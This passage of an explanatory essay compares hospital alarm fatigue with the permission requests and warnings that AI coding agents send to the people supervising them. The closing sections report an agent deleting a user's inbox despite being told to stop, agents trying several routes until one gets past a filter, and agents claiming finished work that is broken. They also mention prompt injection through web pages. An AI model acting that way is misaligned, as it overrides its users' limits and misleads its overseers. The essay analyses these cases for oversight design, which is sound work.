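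The best-known contest for such filters was the 2015 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge. The organizers collected 1,250 intensive care alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms, gave the 38 teams 750 for training, and kept 500 for testing. The scoring penalized suppressing a true alarm five times as heavily as letting a false one through.

### Where to set the threshold

The five-to-one penalty implies that a filter should suppress any alarm with less than a one-in-six chance of being true. If an alarm has probability p of being true, the expected penalty is 5p for suppressing it and 1 − p for showing it, and 5p is smaller when p is below 1/6. By that standard, a filter should hide an alarm that has a 15% chance of being a cardiac arrest.

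Few hospitals would accept that. If suppressing a true alarm is k times as bad as showing a false one, a filter should suppress an alarm only when its probability of being true is below 1/(k + 1). For a hospital that considers a missed arrest 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is about one in 1,000.

Of the 792 alarms for a stopped heart at UCSF, about 531 were false and 261 were true. The detection rates in this table are invented, but the trade-off they show is typical.

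| Filter setting | False alarms suppressed | True alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (95% of false, 5% of true) | 504 | 13 |
| Moderate (80% of false, 1% of true) | 425 | 3 |
| Cautious (50% of false, 0.1% of true) | 266 | Fewer than 1 |

A cardiac arrest often sets off several alarms, so staff may still catch it if a filter suppresses one of them. But a filter that misclassifies a patient's signals once may well do so again a few seconds later.

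The main benefit of filtering these alarms would be that nurses could trust crisis alarms. It would not make a unit much quieter, since removing every false alarm among the six rhythm types that UCSF annotated would have cut the month's audible alarms by only about 3%.

A hospital can also leave every alarm on and label the doubtful ones. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes software that estimates the probability that an alarm is false from the sensor's battery, the age of the electrodes, and whether the patient has left the bed or changed position. The nurse sees the estimate with the alarm. This is safer than hiding the alarm, although a nurse who reads "probably false" may still ignore the alarm. The software gives the four factors equal weight without evidence that they matter equally, and its developers tested it only in a simulated intensive care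 unit with four patients.

### Veritas-RPM

Patients who wear monitors at home move around more than hospital patients and have no nurse nearby to check the sensor. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a filter for alerts from such patients in Britain's National Health Service. The filter first labels each piece of information by source, such as a sensor, the patient or the medical record. It then sends the alert to one or more of six modules, each with rules for a particular cause of false alarms.

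The module for chronic lung disease, for example, accepts an oxygen saturation of 86%, because some of these patients always have low oxygen. In a patient without that history, any reading below 94% needs further evaluation. A final module combines the results and determines whether to alert the clinical team. Misro and colleagues call the modules agents, but the decisions come from fixed rules.

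The researchers tested the filter on 98 synthetic cases, all false alarms. It suppressed 82 (83.7%) and passed on 16. Because the test included no real emergencies, it did not measure how often the filter would hide one, and a program that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%. The researchers also built the cases from the same kinds of false alarm they had designed the filter to recognize, which they acknowledge as a major limitation.

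Some of the 16 failures may have been sensible. In three cases, a possible sensor fault coincided with a possible medical problem, and the filter let the alarm through. Doctors would probably want that with real patients.

Misro and colleagues plan to test the filter on 200 real cases, with targets for false alerts passed on, conflicts between modules, and speed. They set no target for missed emergencies, which matter most for a filter.

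### Training a filter on overrides

A drug alert has no second signal to check it against, so developers often train filters on how clinicians responded to past alerts. The model learns which drugs, doses, patients and clinicians are associated with overrides, then hides new alerts that it predicts clinicians will override.

In a 2022 study, researchers at the University of Utah tested predictive models as filters on about 3.5 million medication alerts. Their best model could have hidden 54% of the alerts while still showing 99% of those that clinicians had accepted.

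The 99% doesn't establish safety because it covers only alerts that clinicians accepted, and they should have accepted others too. The log records wrong overrides the same way as correct ones, so the model learns clinicians' mistakes along with their good judgment, and it learns the most common mistakes best.

The blood-thinner alert in Leuven shows how this could harm a patient. Most overrides needed no correction, but in 88 cases the patient really was on two blood thinners. Those 88 overrides look like the others in the log, so a model trained on the log would probably learn to hide the alert every time. Similarly, a model trained on overrides at Brigham and Women's Hospital might hide warnings about the drug pairs that the hospital had once blocked.

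The error is also hard to correct. Once the software hides an alert, nobody can accept it, so the log contains no evidence that a clinician would have found it useful.

Pharmacists' judgments would be better training data than clicks. Leuven has thousands of these judgments because its pharmacists routinely review overrides. A hospital without such a service could have experts review a sample, and could keep showing a small random share of the alerts that the model would otherwise hide.

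### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, includes a sepsis prediction model in its software. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

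Even correct alerts were often unnecessary because doctors were already treating the patient. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 183 involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Perhaps more importantly, researchers increasingly measure what happens to patients after an alert, as well as whether the prediction was right. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports on a different alert at hospitals in that region. Flagged patients were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour, and deaths in hospital were 14% lower in relative terms.

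### An alert that calls the response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses another Epic model, the Deterioration Index. The index scores each patient from 0 to 100, using 31 items from the record such as vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026).

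If the score passes 60, the software messages the hospital's rapid response team, which goes to patients who are getting worse on ordinary wards. The message includes the main reason for the alert, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The group chose not to alert the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor, to save them work and avoid delays. It had also adjusted the alerts during testing because they were too sensitive.

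The software withholds the message if the patient is already getting intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

In a 2026 *NEJM AI* study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, Thomas Nahass and colleagues compared patients treated before the system was introduced with those treated after. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, the share of stays in which staff called the response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

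After adjustment for differences in risk between the two groups, the odds of death were 18% lower. The raw percentages give a 24% reduction, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences the researchers could measure. At the original death rate, the adjusted result means roughly one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients, which would still be a very large benefit.

### What else changed at the New Jersey hospitals

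A before-and-after comparison credits the alert with everything else that improved in the same period, and a lot changed at RWJBarnabas:

- The group was still installing Epic's record system, and expected to finish in October 2024, after the alert had gone live.
- It introduced a sepsis alert and began reviewing patients' deaths for lessons, according to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*.
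- It reorganized its response teams so that a full team was available at all hours. Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, describes this to Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*.
- It trained staff to use the score.

Having a full response team at night could save lives even if the software never sent a message.

The size of the effect also suggests that the alerts were not the only cause. The response team saw about 12 more patients per 100, and about 3 fewer per 100 died. If the extra visits explained the whole improvement, more than one in four would have had to save a life. Some of the benefit may have come from reaching other patients sooner, but better staffing and training probably helped too. Rutgers Health reports that the researchers credit training, awareness and alerts together.

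The definition of "high-risk" could also have affected the result, because the score depends on what staff enter in the record. If nurses began recording vital signs more often, for example, more patients with a brief abnormality might have crossed the score threshold of 60. Adding these milder cases would lower the group's death rate without saving anyone, and risk adjustment might not fully correct for it.

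A much simpler system had a similar result. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital where software reported abnormal vital signs to a response team. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients to 147 of 2,263, a relative reduction of about 20%, the same as the unadjusted reduction in New Jersey. This was also a before-and-after comparison, so it isn't conclusive, but it raises the possibility that automatically calling a team matters more than how sophisticated the prediction is.

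### Better-controlled studies of deterioration alerts

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied the same Epic score at another hospital, using a stronger design. It covered 9,938 patients and used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be almost equally sick, but only those above it trigger the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert.

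The alert prompted nurses and doctors on four general medical units to assess the patient together. It reduced the risk of a response team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

That study counted response team calls as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey system was designed to produce more of them. Ward staff may call the team less often because they dealt with a problem earlier, which is good for the patient, or simply because a doctor is already there. Deaths are easier to interpret than calls. The result applies mainly to patients near the threshold, and the sickest patients may benefit more or less.

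Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York studied 2,740 patients on four units. For one group, the software sent its alerts to nurses and doctors or a response team, while for the other it created alerts but did not send them, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*. The same model therefore identified the patients in both groups over the same period, but they were not randomly assigned, so the groups could still have differed.

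The best evidence that a predictive model can save lives comes from a trial of a system called CONCERN. The trial randomized 74 hospital units in two health systems and covered about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients on units with the system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% on the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also 11% shorter on units with the system, according to Liu, who summarized the trial for doctors.

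CONCERN analyzes what nurses write in the record and how they document their work, then rates each patient's risk as green, yellow or red. A worried nurse may check a patient more often and leave more notes, perhaps before any vital sign is clearly abnormal. The software can make that concern visible to the doctor, which is different from sending another warning to a nurse who is already worried.

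At least one predictor has passed a randomized test, but NEJM Journal Watch describes the results of systems based on physiological measurements as mixed. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that another model with a similar purpose will work as well.

### An agent that watches intensive care patients

Predictive models that recalculate a patient's score every few minutes can keep raising the same alert. A timer can limit these repeats. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) describes a system that updates its prediction every 20 minutes and pages staff about a high-risk patient, then sends nothing more about that patient for six hours. The drawback is that staff get no new alert if the patient gets much worse during that time.

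In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present an alternative called ICUGuardian. It uses a large language model to follow each patient through an intensive care stay and keeps a record of earlier findings, treatments and alerts.

At the start, ICUGuardian writes a monitoring plan from the clinicians' instructions and published guidelines. Every hour it updates its account of the patient, compares this with the plan, and decides whether to propose an alert. Fixed rules then make the final decision:

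1. If the patient is already receiving the treatment that the alert concerns, the software suppresses it.
2. If it has already sent an alert about the same unresolved problem, it suppresses the new one unless there is fresh evidence and the patient has become worse.
3. If the problem is new, or has returned after resolving, it sends the alert with a written explanation.

A language model can therefore propose the same warning every hour without staff seeing it every hour.

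Yang and colleagues tested ICUGuardian on stored records of 100 stays from three American databases. They replayed each stay hour by hour, hiding later events from the system, for a total of 317.5 patient-days and 7,742 hourly decisions. One task was to anticipate 61 occasions when doctors started a major treatment, such as drugs to raise blood pressure, a ventilator, kidney support or a transfusion.

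| System | Treatment starts anticipated | Alerts | Alerts per start anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICUGuardian, using Qwen3.5 | 48 of 61 (78.7%) | 271 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 as a single agent | 33 of 61 (54.1%) | About 483 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.5 as a single agent | 25 of 61 (41.0%) | 876 | 35.0 |

The single agents had the same patient records and most of the same tools, and could keep simple notes. The comparison with Qwen3.5 is the most informative because ICUGuardian used the same language model, so the difference comes from ICUGuardian's planning, memory and rules. Conventional machine-learning models and fixed rules did worse, anticipating fewer than half of the treatment starts. Two of the machine-learning models issued 72 and 128 alerts for each treatment start they anticipated.

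Most of ICUGuardian's alerts (195 of 271) still did not match a qualifying treatment, so its positive predictive value for individual alerts was at most 28%. Some of the 195 may have been reasonable. For 128 alerts, the patient never started the relevant treatment during the stay, but 83 of those alerts coincided with a relevant abnormality. A doctor may have considered the treatment and decided against it, or may have missed the need for it. Judging alerts by what doctors did has the same weakness as training a filter on overrides.

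Three intensive care doctors also reviewed 46 ICUGuardian alerts, which came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment, and rated their timing as appropriate in 82.6% of assessments. Yang and colleagues included only alerts paired with a treatment that the patient had received, so the 82.6% is not an estimate of how many of ICUGuardian's alerts would be useful.

Suppressing repeat alerts seems to have done little harm, since it accounted for only one of the 13 treatment starts that ICUGuardian missed. In seven others, the software had detected the problem but classified the patient as not yet meeting the criteria for treatment.

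A simple timer achieved much of the same reduction in another task, detecting organ failure and sepsis from several measurements. A fixed rule caught 84.6% of these events but produced 45.3 alerts for each one it caught. Adding a 12-hour pause after each alert cut this to 5.9 alerts per event, though the rule then caught only 69.7% of events. ICUGuardian did better than the rule with the timer on both measures, catching 71.4% of events with 2.6 alerts per event.

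Across all the tasks, ICUGuardian produced 824 alerts, or about 2.6 per patient per day, far fewer than the 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day at UCSF. However, a hospital that installed ICUGuardian would probably keep its bedside alarms, because an hourly check is far too slow for a cardiac arrest. Staff in a 12-bed unit would then get about 31 alerts a day on top of the existing alarms.

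The figures could also be worse in practice, because Yang and colleagues deliberately chose stays with many events. Events are rarer in ordinary patients, so a larger share of alerts would be wrong. Replaying old records also can't show whether staff would respond to the alerts, or whether responding earlier would help the patient. A sensible next step would be to run the software on current patients without showing staff its alerts, and then to randomize which units receive them.

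### What nurses and hospitals report

Nurses who work with AI tools have described them as one more source of interruptions. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute, opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose night shift is based on the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI during the shift. While she is checking on one patient, a virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, tells her to check on another who is at risk of falling. Later she has to correct errors in AI-written summaries and orders.

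A composite story can't show how often such interruptions happen, or whether the second patient would have fallen. But it describes a problem that a study of deaths or falls would not record, because the patient whose assessment the nurse interrupted usually comes to no harm. Wells and Park also object that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors.

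Emory, a health system in Atlanta, extended its AI fall alerts to five hospitals after a pilot reported fewer falls, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). A patient who breaks a hip may never fully recover, so a nurse might accept many interruptions to prevent one fall.

Anderson argues for deterioration alerts because nobody can watch every patient continuously, and software can act as "an extra set of eyes" that combines more than 30 measurements. He also told Southwick that too many alerts would distract staff and create unnecessary work, so RWJBarnabas had tried to balance that against the risk of missing patients who are deteriorating.

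The nurses' complaints and the hospitals' results could both be accurate. To weigh them, a hospital would need to know how many alerts each nurse receives, how much time they take, and how many falls or deaths they prevent. Sending alerts to a response team spares the bedside nurse some interruptions, but the team needs enough staff to make the extra visits.

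## What the hospital record implies for alerts from AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Agents interrupt the people who supervise them many times a day, and few of the interruptions matter, much like the alarms and alerts that nurses and doctors receive. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, the first to use agents on a large scale, and much of it comes from companies that sell coding agents.

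### What agents send to their supervisors

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that crashes. The agent edits files in the project folder without asking, because it runs in a sandbox that limits what it can reach. To download a package from the internet, it has to leave the sandbox, so it stops and shows a permission request. Later it may send a progress notice about how many tests pass, an error report about a missing password, or a warning that the new code has a security flaw.

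A permission request resembles a prescribing alert because it interrupts an action the person wants done, and one click dismisses it. A warning is more like a monitor alarm. It can arrive while the developer is busy with something else, and a developer who ignores it may leave no record of having seen it. Progress notices are closest to the silent text on a monitor's screen.

Agents also stop to ask ordinary questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns by Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. When the agent stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval. The hospital record is less relevant to choices between approaches because they need an answer from the developer.

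### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. These rates have the same weakness as hospital override rates, because they don't show how many requests deserved a refusal.

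Very few of an AI agent's requests for permission may need to be refused. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox, and a second model reviewed those requests and refused 7. A careful person who agreed with the second model would also have approved 99% of the requests.

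Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, so they do not approve everything. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command, and a developer may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and check whether it gets caught. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, a filter that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only six of the commands that the testers refused got past the filter, so using both would have caught 943.

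The testers did much worse than the Philadelphia nurses, who reached actionable alarms in under a minute on average. But the testers were working in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so some may have seen no reason to read carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the filter the default.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this decline, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start.

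Developers say they check AI agents' riskier permission requests more closely and approve some others out of habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). Three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. A third said they had become less careful over time.

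Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions much more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely to approve its actions without close review as developers who did not carefully review the code.

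The longest record of individual reviewers covers finished code rather than permission requests. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient toward all code.

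Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation. But the agents were updated during those months, which may have improved their code, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests reviewers had a backlog. As with nurses, desensitization, sensible triage and lack of time are all possible explanations.

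Often nobody sees an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user approval played a part in 105. It attributes 80 of those cases to users who had set the agent to approve everything automatically, some to escape hundreds of requests per session. Similarly, in the alarm-related deaths in American hospitals, staff had often silenced the alarm or turned it off. At Anthropic's last count, in June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

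### How people answer warnings and notices

OpenAI uses an automated reviewer that comments on possible bugs in new code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers changed the code after 52.7% of the comments. For code written entirely by Codex, the share was 46%. Both figures are far above the acceptance rates for most drug-interaction alerts.

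The reviewer's developers deliberately let it miss some real bugs to reduce false alarms, because they expected people to bypass a noisy tool. Measured in time, their rule is to show a comment if the probability that it is right, multiplied by the time it would save, exceeds the time needed to check it plus the expected time lost to a false alarm. Suppose catching a real bug would save an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a wrong comment wastes another 5. The reviewer should then show any comment with more than about a 15% chance of being right.

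A code change doesn't prove that the reviewer's comment was correct, just as a canceled order doesn't prove that a drug alert was. The acceptance rate also leaves out bugs the reviewer didn't flag.

Timing matters for less urgent messages. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) recorded 229 unprompted offers of help over five days. Developers dismissed 62% of the 39 offers that appeared just after they declined an AI edit. They were more receptive when they had finished a piece of work and were about to save it to the project's history. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study in which delaying code suggestions raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6%. A progress notice could also wait until the user finishes a piece of work, but a warning that an agent is deleting the wrong files must appear immediately.

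### Which hospital findings carry over

| Implication for agents | Basis |
|---|---|
| Few permission requests need a refusal | Measured on agents |
| Sending fewer requests may not make people more careful with the rest | Measured on agents, in one short study; hospitals found small gains |
| Software can sort actions into tiers by how much harm they could do | Accuracy measured on agents; effect on people's attention inferred from hospitals |
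| Showing what an action would do helps people refuse dangerous ones | Measured on agents |
| Letting the agent try a safer method first prevents interruptions | Measured on agents; the risk of hiding repeated problems inferred from hospitals |
| Unanswered warnings should go to a second person | Inferred from hospitals |
| Someone should check a sample of what people or filters let through | Inferred from hospitals; one audit of agent sessions shows that it is feasible |

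**Actionable share.** The Codex reviewer refused about 1% of requests. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that a similar filter in the code editor Cursor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. In the second Philadelphia study, about one alarm in 235 was actionable. The filters refuse some requests by mistake and miss some dangerous ones, so their refusal rates give only a rough idea of how many requests needed refusing.

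Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people refuse more overreaching requests when they see fewer harmless ones. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on all 18 actions. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, for the participants to decide.

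People who saw 18 requests blocked 59.6% of the seven, and people who saw ten blocked 53.9%. The gap could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the shorter list helped. The decisions took only about two minutes in total, so the study could not show what happens after weeks of requests. Some of the seven were also arguably welcome. For example, most people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

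*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a simulation that assumed people tire with each request. Reducing the number of requests helped only if the remaining ones were important. The result resembles the one in Baltimore, where removing intermediate drug alerts did little to improve responses to the alerts that remained.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting agents' actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Claude Code's auto mode allows searches and edits inside the project without review, and sends riskier actions to a filter. In Anthropic's March tests, the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted.

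The rare-event arithmetic applies here too. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The filter would block about eight of them along with 40 safe ones, so only about 17% of its blocks would be correct.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who writes "clean up" may not have agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Drug alerts can fail in a similar way when the software has data on which drugs interact but not on what the doctor intends.

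Users may not be the best people to set the tiers. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions that the software asked them about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of overstepping actions. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons with it are weaker than the comparison between the other two groups.

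Most permission requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This gives about as much context as the Philadelphia ward's text messages did. For example, a developer who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in the file to run.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, the user had allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices. The tool and the recipient were both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looked wrong.

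| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of the summary sentence over the log is less certain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Participants may also do worse at work, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave them far more reason to be suspicious than a developer who sees one unsafe request in a hundred.

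The agent equivalent of an alarm delay is to refuse an action and let the agent look for a safer one. The Codex reviewer refused seven actions. The agent continued safely after four of these refusals, and the other three reached the user. Cursor interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of conversations.

This kind of delay is safer than the one on a bedside monitor, because the agent's dangerous action is on hold, whereas a patient's low oxygen continues during an alarm delay. But either delay can hide a repeated problem. An agent might try several routes to the same harmful result until one gets past the filter, so Claude Code alerts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

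None of the agent studies described here tested escalation, which means passing an unanswered warning to a colleague, so the case for it depends on the hospital record. It makes most sense for agents that run overnight or control something shared, such as a company's website. The colleague would need enough context to act, and somebody would have to limit the number of warnings so that they don't all end up with one person.

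Pharmacists in Leuven caught mistakes by auditing overridden alerts. Only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited AI agents' actions, although software can record every action automatically.

Anthropic had a model re-examine Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The result shows that large audits are possible. It is weaker evidence that auto mode is safer, because users chose their own mode and the percentages leave out sessions that were never flagged.

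### An alert budget

Suppose a supervisor gets 400 alerts a day from agents, 1% of them need action, and each takes half a minute to check. (Participants in Hossain's study took about that long when they had the full context.) The supervisor spends 200 minutes a day to find four problems, or 50 minutes for each.

A filter that removes 90% of the 396 unnecessary alerts leaves about 40. If it also loses one real alert in ten, 3.6 of the four remain on average. The supervisor then gets about 43 alerts a day and needs about 22 minutes to check them, or six minutes per real problem found.

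The filter saves almost three hours a day but loses 10% of the real alerts. A supervisor who used to catch every real alert would therefore find fewer problems with the filter. One who used to catch less than 90% could find more, but only if their catch rate on the remaining alerts rose by more than a ninth.

| Share of real alerts the supervisor catches | Found per day without the filter | Found per day with it |
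|---|---|---|
| 95% before, 100% after | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 60% before, 54% after (as in Yan's study) | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 5% before, 17% after (as in Anthropic's planted test) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last row is based on the assumption that a supervisor with 43 alerts would behave like the testers early in a session, and a supervisor with 400 would behave like testers who had already seen 50. The filter would then triple the number of problems found, but the supervisor would still miss most of them. Letting the filter block the 43 actions itself could work better. It would stop 3.6 of the four dangerous actions and wrongly block about 40 safe ones, which would do little harm if the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

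The supervisor could also use the saved time to check alerts more carefully. With the original 200 minutes, they could spend more than four and a half minutes on each of the 43 alerts.

Half a minute per alert probably understates the time lost to an interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* cites research in which developers interrupted while fixing a bug took 10 to 15 minutes to recover. If one alert in ten broke the supervisor's concentration for ten minutes, 400 alerts would take up another 400 minutes, or most of a working day.

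Random checks would rarely find the real alerts that the filter removes. It removes about 357 alerts a day, and only about one in 890 of those is real. A supervisor who checked 20 of them every day would find one lost problem about every six weeks. Planting alerts known to be real, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands and the Philadelphia researchers did with simulated alarms, would measure the loss much faster.

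### Where the comparison fails

An agent can usually stop and wait for an answer, while a patient whose heart has stopped cannot. The main cost of a slow reply to a permission request is that the agent sits idle. Developers can also undo many of an agent's actions, since they keep earlier versions of their code. Anthropic estimated from nearly a million actions by agents using its models that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. (A model made the estimate, and some of the actions may have been simulated.)

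It can therefore be reasonable to let an agent work and check the result afterward, which would be reckless with most drugs. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to do this. They let it run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may skip approvals partly because they supervise differently, rather than because they pay less attention.

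Some agent failures, however, are as urgent as a monitor alarm. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. In such cases, a stop control that works immediately matters more than a well-designed request.

A second difference is that an agent may write the alert about its own conduct, including the justification for its next action. Bedside monitors can be wrong, but they report on patients, as does the intensive care agent described earlier. In Wu's survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, so that the agent describes a harmful action as part of the task.

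Anthropic's filter receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. When its engineers included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the filter got worse at catching actions that overstepped. *Approve What, Exactly?* likewise concludes that an agent's account of where an action came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval. Any context added to an approval request should therefore come from a separate record of what the agent did. In Hossain's system, an independent program tracks which files were used to produce which others.

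The number of beds limits a hospital's alarms, and each nurse has only a few patients. Alerts from agents have no comparable limit, because a developer can start another agent in seconds. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. If each agent made 20 requests an hour (an invented figure) and each request took half a minute to check, four agents would take up 40 minutes of every hour and six would take up the whole hour. A hospital with too many alarms can hire more nurses, but a company that uses agents to save labor will be reluctant to hire people to watch them.

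Agents also change much faster than lists of drug interactions. Clarithromycin will interact with simvastatin next year as it does now, so a hospital can improve its alert for the pair over many years. A new version of an agent may make different mistakes from the last one, so what a supervisor has learned about which requests are usually harmless may no longer apply. Filters also go out of date. Cursor's developers had to relabel their test cases whenever they changed which actions the filter should catch. They also ran each case repeatedly, because a filter that allows the same action six times and blocks it four times is not yet applying a clear rule.
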